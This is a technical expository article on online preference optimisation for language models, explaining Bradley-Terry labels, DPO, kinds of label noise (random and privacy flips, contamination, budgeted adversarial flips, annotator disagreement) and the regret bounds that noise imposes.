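# Robustness of online preference optimisation to noisy human feedback labels

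## Learning online from pairwise comparisons

Online preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about its own output. The model generates two responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and the training algorithm makes responses like the preferred one more probable. The updated model then generates the next pair. Developers use the method to make a model more helpful, truthful or harmless after it has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. It is a branch of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the practice of tuning a model on people's reactions to its output.

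The method is in current use. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes online training of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on about 243,000 prompts per pass. The larger model was first trained on a fixed set of comparisons. In any such run some picks will be wrong, and the harm they do depends on the steps between the pick and the next update.

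### Why people compare and do not score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human judgements of short video clips. They asked people to compare clips rather than score them because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk with 100 people per task, and randomly assigned each person to score items or compare them. They then converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had scored higher. Direct comparisons were faster and had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. The error rates were 17% for comparing against 46% for scoring when people judged distances between cities, 6% against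 18% for the areas of circles, and 29% against 31% for the originality and clarity of advertising taglines. For the taglines, "error" could only mean disagreement between people.

One problem with scores is that raters use the same scale differently. In the annotation study of aesthetic judgement in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. A rater who marks everything down by a point still ranks two items in the same order, so a comparison removes the offset.

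Comparisons also have drawbacks. Each yields a single bit, while a score can take many values, and Shah and colleagues concluded that comparisons give better estimates overall only when the noise per comparison is low enough. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) adds that pairwise preferences can be intransitive: a person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. On the five tasks with a known right answer, people in the comparing group chose wrongly between 6% and 40% of the time.

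### From comparisons to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

Training needs a quantity to increase, and a pile of comparisons is not one. The usual bridge is to assume that every response $a$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden number $r(x,a)$, its reward, and that the rewards of two responses fix the odds of a labeller choosing one over the other. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes this precise:

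$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an example of a link function, which is an increasing function that turns a reward difference into a preference probability. If $a$ has a reward 1 higher than $b$, the probability that $a$ is preferred is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess work on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

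The preference label $y$ records the labeller's answer as +1 for $a$ and -1 for $b$. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the label has probability $\sigma\big(y\,(r(x,a)-r(x,b))\big)$ in both cases.

The model's probabilities depend only on reward differences, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves them unchanged. The labels are random even when nobody makes a mistake. With a reward difference of 1, 27 labels in 100 go to the worse response, and this randomness is useful because the size of the difference can be estimated from the 73 to 27 split. Corrupted labels add noise on top of this randomness.

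Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing the worse response shrinks towards zero as the difference in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people make mistakes however obvious the answer. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that a single reward per response forces preferences to be transitive, and notes that reward models fitted this way predict labels with only about 70% accuracy. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most pairs differ by about 1 in reward, even the true reward could not predict more than 73% of the labels. The objection about transitivity still holds, but nearly all the theory of noisy labels starts from Bradley-Terry or another link function.

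### How far the model may move

Maximising reward alone would be reckless, since the estimate of the reward is good only for responses similar to those that labellers have seen. The standard aim is therefore the KL-regularised objective. Write $\pi$ for the policy, meaning the model in training seen as a distribution over responses, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy, the fixed model from which training starts. The objective is

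$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big(r(x,a)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}\left(r(x,a) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)}\right),$$

with prompts from a fixed distribution and responses from $\pi$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta > 0$ sets the price of parting.

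A small example shows how strongly $\beta$ affects the policy. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with rewards that differ by 1. The best policy then favours the better response by odds of $e^{1/\beta}$ to 1. These odds are 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, 7.4 to 1 at $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is small, the penalty barely restrains the policy from following the estimated reward, even if the estimate is wrong. One reason Ye and colleagues give for keeping the penalty is that labellers have limited time and attention and can make mistakes.

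### Direct preference optimisation

Early RLHF systems first fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a single stage is enough, with a method, DPO, that follows from a short derivation.

The policy that maximises $J_\beta$ has a closed form. It is the reference policy, reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

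$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the maximum, substitute it back: the objective becomes the average of $\beta \log Z(x)$, which no choice of policy affects, minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, which is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$. As a recipe the formula is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward turns it into something better:

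$$r(x,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

So the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference policy reveals the reward, up to a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry probabilities involve only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the intractable term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label in terms of policies. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, and define

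$$h_\theta(x,a,b) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(b \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b \mid x)},$$

the reward difference that the policy implies. Fitting by maximum likelihood then means minimising the DPO loss, the average over the data of

$$-\log \sigma\big(y\, h_\theta(x,a,b)\big).$$

This is the log loss used in binary classification. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-y\,h_\theta)$, which is large when the policy's implied ranking contradicts the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model can degenerate. But when the policy already ranks a pair correctly, the weight gives a reversed label more influence than a correct one. If the implied difference is 3, a correct label gets a weight of 0.05 and a reversed label gets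 0.95, about twenty times as much.

### The online protocol

Nothing in the loss fixes where the two responses come from. Rafailov and colleagues used a dataset collected before training, which makes their version offline. In the online version the policy supplies its own material. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, and Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, both set it out over $T$ rounds. Round $t$ goes as follows:

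1. A prompt $x_t$ arrives from a fixed distribution.
2. The current policy $\pi_t$ generates a response $a_t$. The rival response $b_t$ comes from $\pi_t$ as well, or from some other policy such as the reference policy.
3. The labeller compares them and returns $y_t$, which is +1 or -1.
4. The algorithm adds the pair and its label to the data and refits the policy. The result is $\pi_{t+1}$, which generates the next response.

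Theorists judge online learning either by the quality of the final policy or by regret, the reward lost during learning. Updating a large model after every comparison takes too much computation, so Ye and colleagues collect a large batch of pairs between updates. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the policy that generates responses lag behind the policy in training by 1, 5, 10 or 100 update steps, and treat offline training as the limit of infinite lag.

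In their experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, online training clearly did better than offline training, but it did not need to be fully online. Accuracy on the mathematics benchmark Math500 was 47.4% before this training, 53.7% after offline DPO, and between 57% and 59% for all the online and partly online variants. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the win rate rose from 27.3% to 53.2% with offline training and to 83.1% with fully online training.

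Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) narrowed down the cause in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by keeping the loss identical and changing only the source of the responses. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally did better on all four datasets, even though only the offline runs benefited from a search over settings. This result was not obvious in advance, because the automatic labeller in the online runs had learned from the same comparisons that the offline runs used.

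One natural explanation for the gap is that a fixed dataset misses the responses a better policy would give. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two models of the same family, one of which might supply data for the other, and concluded that we should not expect to learn the optimal policy from data collected in advance. Tang and colleagues found that coverage alone did not convincingly account for the gap, though data from a policy close to the starting one did help offline training. Christiano and colleagues had seen a problem with stale feedback years earlier. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

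### What a wrong label does online

A wrong label in a fixed dataset corrupts one term of the loss and pulls the policy in the wrong direction, but it doesn't change the other pairs. In online learning, a wrong label also affects later data, because it changes $\pi_{t+1}$, which determines the responses the labeller sees next.

If both responses in a pair are sampled from the current policy, a good response with a probability of 10% appears in about 19% of pairs. If a few wrong labels push its probability down to 0.1%, it appears in only 0.2% of pairs, and most of the comparisons that would have corrected the mistake never happen. Xie and colleagues proved that the same problem can occur without corrupted labels. If the reference policy gives the best response too little probability, online DPO can miss it for a number of rounds exponential in $1/\beta$, so they add an exploration bonus.

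The loop can also correct the effect of a bad label. As long as the policy still produces the response in question, new labels keep arriving and can outweigh the bad one, whereas a fixed dataset gets no new labels. Experiments are needed to show which tendency is stronger, and *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) provides some evidence. Fu and Xue trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, generating new pairs each round and reversing each label with a set probability. The table gives the win rate, in per cent, against the model before preference training.

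| Share of labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 0.3 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |

With clean labels, every round helped. With 10% of labels reversed, the gap relative to clean labels was 1.4 points after the first round, 0.5 after the second and 4.2 after the third. With 30% reversed, the gap grew steadily from 5.2 to 10.7 points, and the third round erased nearly all of the second round's gain. These results are consistent with errors compounding, but the experiment cannot isolate how, because Fu and Xue also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy after each round, as iterative versions of DPO commonly do. A bad update therefore affected both the new pairs and the reference policy that was meant to restrain the model.

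### Who supplies the labels

Preference labels now often come from AI models, because asking people to judge fresh responses throughout training is slow and costly. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the common substitute, a second language model that reads each new pair and picks one response. AI judges also label fixed datasets, as in *Jais 2* (2026), where a frontier model chose the preferred responses for the Arabic-centred models. A model can also judge its own output, but Wang, He and colleagues (2024) warn in *CREAM* that self-judging forces a choice between responses of similar quality and that the resulting bias may build up from one iteration to the next.

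Wang and colleagues use one labelling function for all these arrangements, whether the labels come from a person, a stronger model or the policy itself. The theory of noisy labels similarly treats the labeller as a source that returns +1 or -1. At best, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry probability, and sometimes they also contain errors.

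## Kinds of noise in preference labels

A theory of noisy labels needs a definition of the clean label and a rule for how the recorded label differs from it. We assume clean labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, in which a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $q$. Our running example is a pair with $q$ = 90%, which corresponds to a reward difference of $\log 9$, or about 2.20. The rules differ mainly in who or what controls which labels are wrong, and this largely determines whether more data can undo the harm.

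### Randomness that carries information

On the example pair, the 10 in 100 clean labels that favour the worse response are not errors, because the 90 to 10 split shows the size of the reward difference. Without randomness, a difference of 0.1 would produce the same labels as a difference of 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, for sequences of actions, unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry randomness reveal the sizes of reward differences, while comparisons without randomness reveal only the order. The proof relies heavily on the exact form of the randomness.

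It also relies on a known scale. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, define "uncertain" labels by dividing the reward difference by a number $\omega$ before applying the sigmoid. With $\omega = 2$, the 90% preference becomes 75%. But a labeller with $\omega = 1$ would have the same label probabilities if the rewards were half as far apart. The same problem arises in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026), where crowdworkers differ in competence. The probability of a label depends only on the worker's competence times the reward difference, so doubling every reward and halving every competence leaves the probabilities unchanged.

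### Random flips

Under random flips, chance reverses each label with probability $p < 1/2$, whatever the pair. This is the usual model of a careless slip, such as a click on the wrong button. The observed probability is

$$\tilde q = (1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q) = p + (1-2p)\,q.$$

If the example pair receives 100 labels and $p = 0.3$, then on average 63 of the 90 labels for the better response stay unchanged, and 3 of the 10 labels for the worse response flip. The observed preference for the better response falls from 90% to 66%, and its log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.66. The better response is still preferred, because $\tilde q - \tfrac12 = (1-2p)(q - \tfrac12)$ has the same sign as $q - \tfrac12$ when $p < \tfrac12$.

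With labels coded +1 and -1, the average label on this pair falls from 0.8 to 0.32. Multiplying by the noise factor $c = 1/(1-2p)$, here 2.5, restores it to 0.8. This also multiplies the random fluctuations in the average, so the statistical error grows by a factor of $c$ and the number of labels needed by a factor of $c^2$.

| Flip rate $p$ | Noise factor $c$ | $c^2$ | 90% preference appears as | Log-odds (2.20 when clean) |
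|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 82% | 1.52 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.3 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 58% | 0.32 |

A learner that treats flipped labels as correct underestimates large reward differences proportionally more than small ones, whereas $\omega$ rescales all differences by the same factor. At $p = 0.3$, even a unanimous preference shows up as 70%, so the observed log-odds can never exceed 0.85. The example difference shrinks to 30% of its true size, while a very small difference shrinks only to 40%.

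Some flips are deliberate. Randomised response, which dates from 1965, protects people who answer sensitive questions by reversing some answers at random before anyone else sees them. For preference labels, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, use the standard version with a privacy parameter $\varepsilon > 0$ and

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}, \qquad c = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

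Any reported label is then at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as probable under one true answer as under the other, a guarantee called $\varepsilon$-local differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the flip rate is 27% and $c$ is 2.16. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a much stricter guarantee, the flip rate is 47.5% and $c$ is about 20. These are mathematically ordinary random flips, so Weng and colleagues also apply their results on private labels to accidental flips. In practice, the designer of a privacy mechanism knows $p$ exactly, whereas the rate of accidental flips has to be estimated.

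The flip rate may also differ between the two labels. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that two different rates give the same average loss as a single rate equal to their average, weighted by how often each true label occurs. This is because the sign of a label depends only on which response comes first, so swapping the responses turns +1 into -1. If the order is random, a tendency to err towards the first position averages out.

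The noise in their motivating example is harder to remove. An annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3's, regardless of quality, will do so whichever position it appears in. Shuffling doesn't help, because the error depends on the response and not on the sign of the label.

### Contamination

In Huber's contamination model, each label comes from the clean distribution with probability $1-\alpha$ and from an arbitrary, unknown distribution with probability $\alpha$. If $a$ has probability $b$ under the unknown distribution, the observed probability of $a$ is $(1-\alpha)\,q + \alpha\, b$, where $b$ is unknown and can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues let $b$ vary from pair to pair. Weng and colleagues give recording errors and deliberate manipulation as causes of contamination.

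With $\alpha = 0.1$, the 90% preference can appear as anything from 81% to 91%, so the better response still appears preferred. A true 55% preference can appear as anything from 49.5% to 59.5%, which includes values where the worse response appears preferred. Bad labels can reverse a true preference $q$ once $\alpha$ exceeds $1 - 1/(2q)$, which is about 9% for the 55% pair and 44% for the 90% pair.

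More labels don't solve this. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and the observed share for $a$ is exactly 49.5%. The true preference for $a$ might be 55%, with every bad label going to $b$, or 45%, with nine in ten bad labels going to $a$. Both cases produce identical data, so no algorithm can tell which response is better.

Random flips are a mild special case of contamination. If the bad labels come from a fair coin, contamination at rate $2p$ gives exactly the same label probabilities as flips at rate $p$. Christiano and colleagues assumed a labeller who answers at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. A fair coin shifts the preference probability for every pair towards 50% by an amount the learner can calculate and undo, whereas an unknown source may shift different pairs in different directions.

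In the online setting, Weng and colleagues first assume that the bad distribution in each round is independent of the other rounds, then extend their analysis to a bad distribution that depends on the history. In both versions, which labels are bad is still random.

### An adversary with a budget

An adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies a simplified form of online preference learning in which the reward is a linear function of known features. In each round, the adversary sees the pair and the true label, then decides whether to reverse it. The adversary may reverse at most $C$ labels over the whole run.

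Di and colleagues study a "strong" adversary, which sees what the learner chose before deciding what to do, whereas a "weak" one has to decide beforehand. They contrast this setting with earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in which the adversary tampers with a full table of comparisons before the learner selects a pair. Di and colleagues consider their version more realistic because someone who tampers with feedback can usually see what it is about.

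An adversary who sees the true labels can flip only those that favour the better response, so no flip is wasted. If 100 labels on a 55% pair split 55 to 45, the adversary can reverse the majority by flipping six of the 55. Reversing a 90 to 10 split on the 90% pair takes 41 flips. A contaminating source that always votes for the worse response is less efficient, because on the 55% pair, 45% of the labels it replaces would have favoured that response anyway.

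The budget is a fixed number of flips, so it covers a smaller share of the labels in a longer run. A budget of 1,000 flips covers 10% of a run of 10,000 rounds but only 0.1% of a run of a million, whereas under contamination at rate $\alpha$ the number of corrupted labels grows with the run. However, the adversary can use the whole budget in the first rounds or on a single response. In online training, early labels influence which responses the policy generates later, so the timing of the flips can matter as much as their number.

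### Flips that depend on the pair

A fixed flip rate is convenient but not very plausible, since some comparisons are harder to judge than others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe labelling in two stages. The annotator first forms a judgement that follows the Bradley-Terry model. An outside cause, such as distraction or malicious alteration, may then reverse the label, with a probability that depends on the prompt and the two responses. The formula for $\tilde q$ stays the same, but each pair now has its own flip rate.

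Xu and colleagues predict that rate from the lengths of the responses, their perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) and the gap between their estimated rewards. They allow the flip rate to exceed 1/2. A rate of 60% turns the 90% preference into 42%, so the noise reverses the preference for that pair.

Experimenters have built this kind of noise in several ways:

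- *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flips labels according to response length, so that shorter answers look better. At flip rates of 20% and above, Dr. DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than plain DPO.
- *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels for which of two comparisons shows the stronger preference, and flips them more often when the two strengths are close.
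- *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) simulates an annotator with several faults at once. The simulation puts unequal weights on the steps of a sequence, skips some queries and records near-ties as ties. It draws the remaining labels from the Bradley-Terry model and then flips a fixed share of them.

A high rate of disagreement on close pairs is not evidence that annotators mislabel them more often. If the true preference for one response is 55%, about 45 labels in 100 will favour the other response even with no flips. Flips also change the observed preference less on close pairs, because flipping labels with probability $p$ lowers a true preference of $q$ by $p\,(2q-1)$. At $p = 0.3$, a 55% preference drops by 3 percentage points and a 90% preference by 24.

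### Flips and contamination together

Random flips and contamination can occur in the same data, and their order matters. Zhou and Zhang illustrate this in *Locally Private and Robust Multi-Armed Bandits* with online advertising, where a user's device adds random noise to an engagement score for privacy. Someone may fake the interactions on the device before the noise is added, or alter the scores afterwards, while the platform collects them. Zhou and Zhang call the first case corruption-then-LDP (CTL) and the second LDP-then-corruption (LTC), where LDP stands for local differential privacy.

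Suppose $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ for the 90% preference, and every bad label favours the worse response. If contamination comes first, the preference drops to 81%, and the flips then reduce it to 62.4%. If $p$ is known, undoing the flips recovers 81%. If the flips come first, the preference drops to 66%, and contamination then reduces it to 59.4%. Undoing the flips in this case gives only 73.5%.

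Late contamination is worse because the correction multiplies the average label by $c$. The flips shrink the average effect of labels corrupted before them by the same factor, so the correction only restores that effect to its original size, whereas it magnifies the effect of labels corrupted afterwards. Close preferences are especially vulnerable. Reversing the 55% preference takes a contamination rate of about 9% before the flips but only about 4% after them, because the flips reduce the preference to 52%.

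Privacy therefore makes later tampering more effective, and increasingly so as the privacy gets stricter. Zhou and Zhang regard tampering both before and after the privacy step as the most realistic case, and find that its worst-case error grows at the same rate as when tampering happens only after that step.

### When disagreement counts as noise

The definitions so far all assume that each pair has one clean probability, which comes from one reward function. Whether a label is an error then depends on whose reward the training is supposed to recover, which is harder to decide with real annotators.

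Labels can disagree because annotators value different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, the other 20% want the information, and everyone answers truthfully, the labels split 80 to 20. A single labeller with a reward difference of 1.39 would produce the same split, and so would a unanimous population with a flip rate of 20%. A developer who assumes that the labels were flipped and corrects for it erases the preference of the low-income students.

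Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when one Bradley-Terry reward is fitted to a mixed population and every pair is equally likely to come up, the reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability of winning against the others. This ranking can put a response above one that most annotators prefer. Suppose that 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the higher reward although most annotators prefer A.

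The result depends on which responses are compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) defines the Borda score relative to the distribution of responses used for comparison, which changes with the policy in online training. If the policy stops generating C, new comparisons favour A. Annotators can also manipulate the result. In this example, A's supporters could put A first by falsely reporting that they prefer C to B, and those labels would be deliberate errors rather than sincere disagreement.

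Sincere differences between annotators are noise only if the goal is to learn the preferences of some narrower group. They appear to be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that more than 30% of examples in two preference datasets contain disagreement, and that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of those cases.

A tired annotator fits several of the definitions, depending on what tiredness does. If it produces occasional random answers, the result is random flips. If it makes every comparison equally blurry, it acts like a larger $\omega$ and preserves the order. The damaging case is uneven attention, which Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models by writing the log-odds of a label as $\eta + \beta\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the reward difference the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention paid to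 that pair, and $\eta$ is a default habit, such as choosing the longer answer. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.)

Annotators can split evenly on a comparison because the responses are about equally good, or because one has a serious flaw that few of them notice. The labels look the same in both cases. Xing also shows that when some differences are easier to notice than others, a learned ranking can be reversed even if the majority is right on every pair. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks B above A because B's advantage over C happened to be easier to see than A's.

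Labels alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, because any set of rewards can fit any set of label frequencies if annotators are assumed to have suitable default habits. Other evidence, such as records of how annotators read the responses, may help. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) collected such records and found that re-reading was associated with agreement between annotators, and longer, looping reading paths with disagreement.

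Even a learner who knows the true rewards often cannot tell whether a particular label is wrong. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a label that is equally likely to be clean or flipped. The best test is wrong 10% of the time when one response is preferred with 90% probability, and 45% of the time when that probability is 55%. Finding every flip among $n$ labels requires reward differences of about $\log n$. For 10,000 labels that is 9.2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 99.99%.

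Forcing annotators to choose between two equally good answers is harmless if they choose at random. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a 50% probability when their rewards are equal, and random choices match this, so neither label is an error. The model has no separate outcome for a tie, but *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, that assign some probability to ties. Breaking ties by habit contaminates the labels, and creates a lasting bias if the habit is widespread. For example, if 80% of annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers, the learner would fit a reward difference of 1.39 where none exists.

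Forced choices can also hide the absence of any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point to survey research in which answers changed dramatically once people could say "I don't know". They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning, but not if the choice depends only on the wording or the order of presentation. In two datasets of human ratings, they found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions, which symmetric random flips do not explain. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale.

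## Regret and the lower bounds that noise imposes

Label noise does harm through its effect on the trained model's responses, so measuring that harm requires a score for policies. With such a score, we can also calculate the minimum loss that each kind of noise forces on any possible algorithm.

### The gap of one policy and the regret of a run

The suboptimality gap of a policy is its shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$ on an objective $J$. A run of $T$ rounds produces policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$, and the regret of the run is the sum of their gaps:

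$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi), \qquad \mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Gap}(\pi_t).$$

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines both quantities this way for the KL-regularised objective. The gap is a suitable measure when a developer trains a model privately and releases only the final version. If a service learns from its own users, regret is more suitable because those users receive every poor response the model gives while it is learning.

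Regret divided by $T$ is the average gap. At least one policy in the run has a gap no larger than this average, and a policy picked at random from the run has the average gap in expectation. A regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds guarantees that some policy has a gap of at most 0.01, and regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ yields a gap of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses the same step to prove that some round has at most the average uncertainty.

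It is difficult to know which round that was. The algorithms of Weng and colleagues return whichever policy in the run scores highest on the true objective, but in practice a developer would have to estimate those scores. A good final model also does not imply low regret. An algorithm that shows random responses throughout and fits a policy at the end may return an excellent model, but its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

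### Plain and regularised objectives

The plain objective is expected reward without the KL penalty, and the best policy under it always gives the best response. Under the KL-regularised objective, the gap has a simple form, which follows from the derivation of DPO:

$$J_\beta(\pi^*) - J_\beta(\pi) = \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The KL divergence is approximately quadratic near its minimum. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability, their rewards are nearly equal, and the learner's estimate of the reward difference is off by a small amount $e$. The regularised gap is then about $e^2/(8\beta)$, so halving the error quarters the gap. The plain gap can be as large as $e$, so halving the error only halves its maximum.

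Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that low regularised regret does not imply low plain regret. With two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the best regularised policy at $\beta = 1$ still gives the worse response 27% of the time. Over a million rounds, its regularised regret is zero, but its plain regret is about 270,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, the plain regret falls to 45.

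One inequality covers the general case. For a single prompt with best response $a^*$,

$$\text{plain gap of } \pi \;\le\; \text{regularised gap of } \pi + \beta \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^*)}.$$

The last term is the KL penalty for a policy that always outputs $a^*$. If the reference policy gives $a^*$ a probability of 1/2 and $\beta = 0.1$, the term is 0.07. If $a^*$ is instead a long text with probability $e^{-100}$, the term is 10, and the inequality is useless unless the range of rewards is much wider than 10.

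Ji and colleagues worked out how the two kinds of regret are related in a multi-armed bandit, where the learner picks one of $K$ actions each round and sees a noisy reward for that action only. When $\beta$ is below about $\sqrt{K/T}$, the best achievable regularised regret has order $\sqrt{KT}$, the same as without a penalty. Above that threshold, it lies between orders $(K/\beta)\log T$ and $(K/\beta)\log^2 T$.

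Any fixed $\beta$ passes the threshold once $T$ exceeds $K/\beta^2$. For ten actions, that takes about 1,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ and 100,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) cites 0.01 to 0.02 as the best values of $\beta$ for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons. But a language model can give far more than ten responses, so we can't tell from these figures which regime a real training run is in.

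### Which responses count

Each round of preference learning shows two responses, and the definition of regret above counts only one of them. The convention is different in dueling bandits, where a learner picks two options per round and sees only which one won. Regret there normally includes the gaps of both options, as it does in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026). *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* defines both versions. If $\pi_t'$ is the policy that supplies the second response, the two-sided version is

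$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\text{two-sided}}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_t) + \mathrm{Gap}(\pi_t')}{2}.$$

The versions agree when both responses come from the current policy, but they can differ greatly when the second always comes from the reference policy, as in the algorithms of Xie and colleagues and of Weng and colleagues. The reference policy never improves, so the two-sided regret is at least $\tfrac{T}{2}\,\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the reference policy chooses evenly between two responses whose rewards differ by 1, the plain version grows by at least 0.25 per round even after the trained policy is perfect.

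Linear growth of this kind reflects what users were shown and does not mean learning failed. The learner in *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* also compares new options with a reference option, but it picks a better reference after each phase, so the second term can shrink. If only paid labellers see the second response, a one-sided measure is more sensible. Papers also differ in which side they count. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) sample one response from their current best policy and the other from a policy that favours uncertain responses. Their regret bound covers only the policy that favours uncertain responses.

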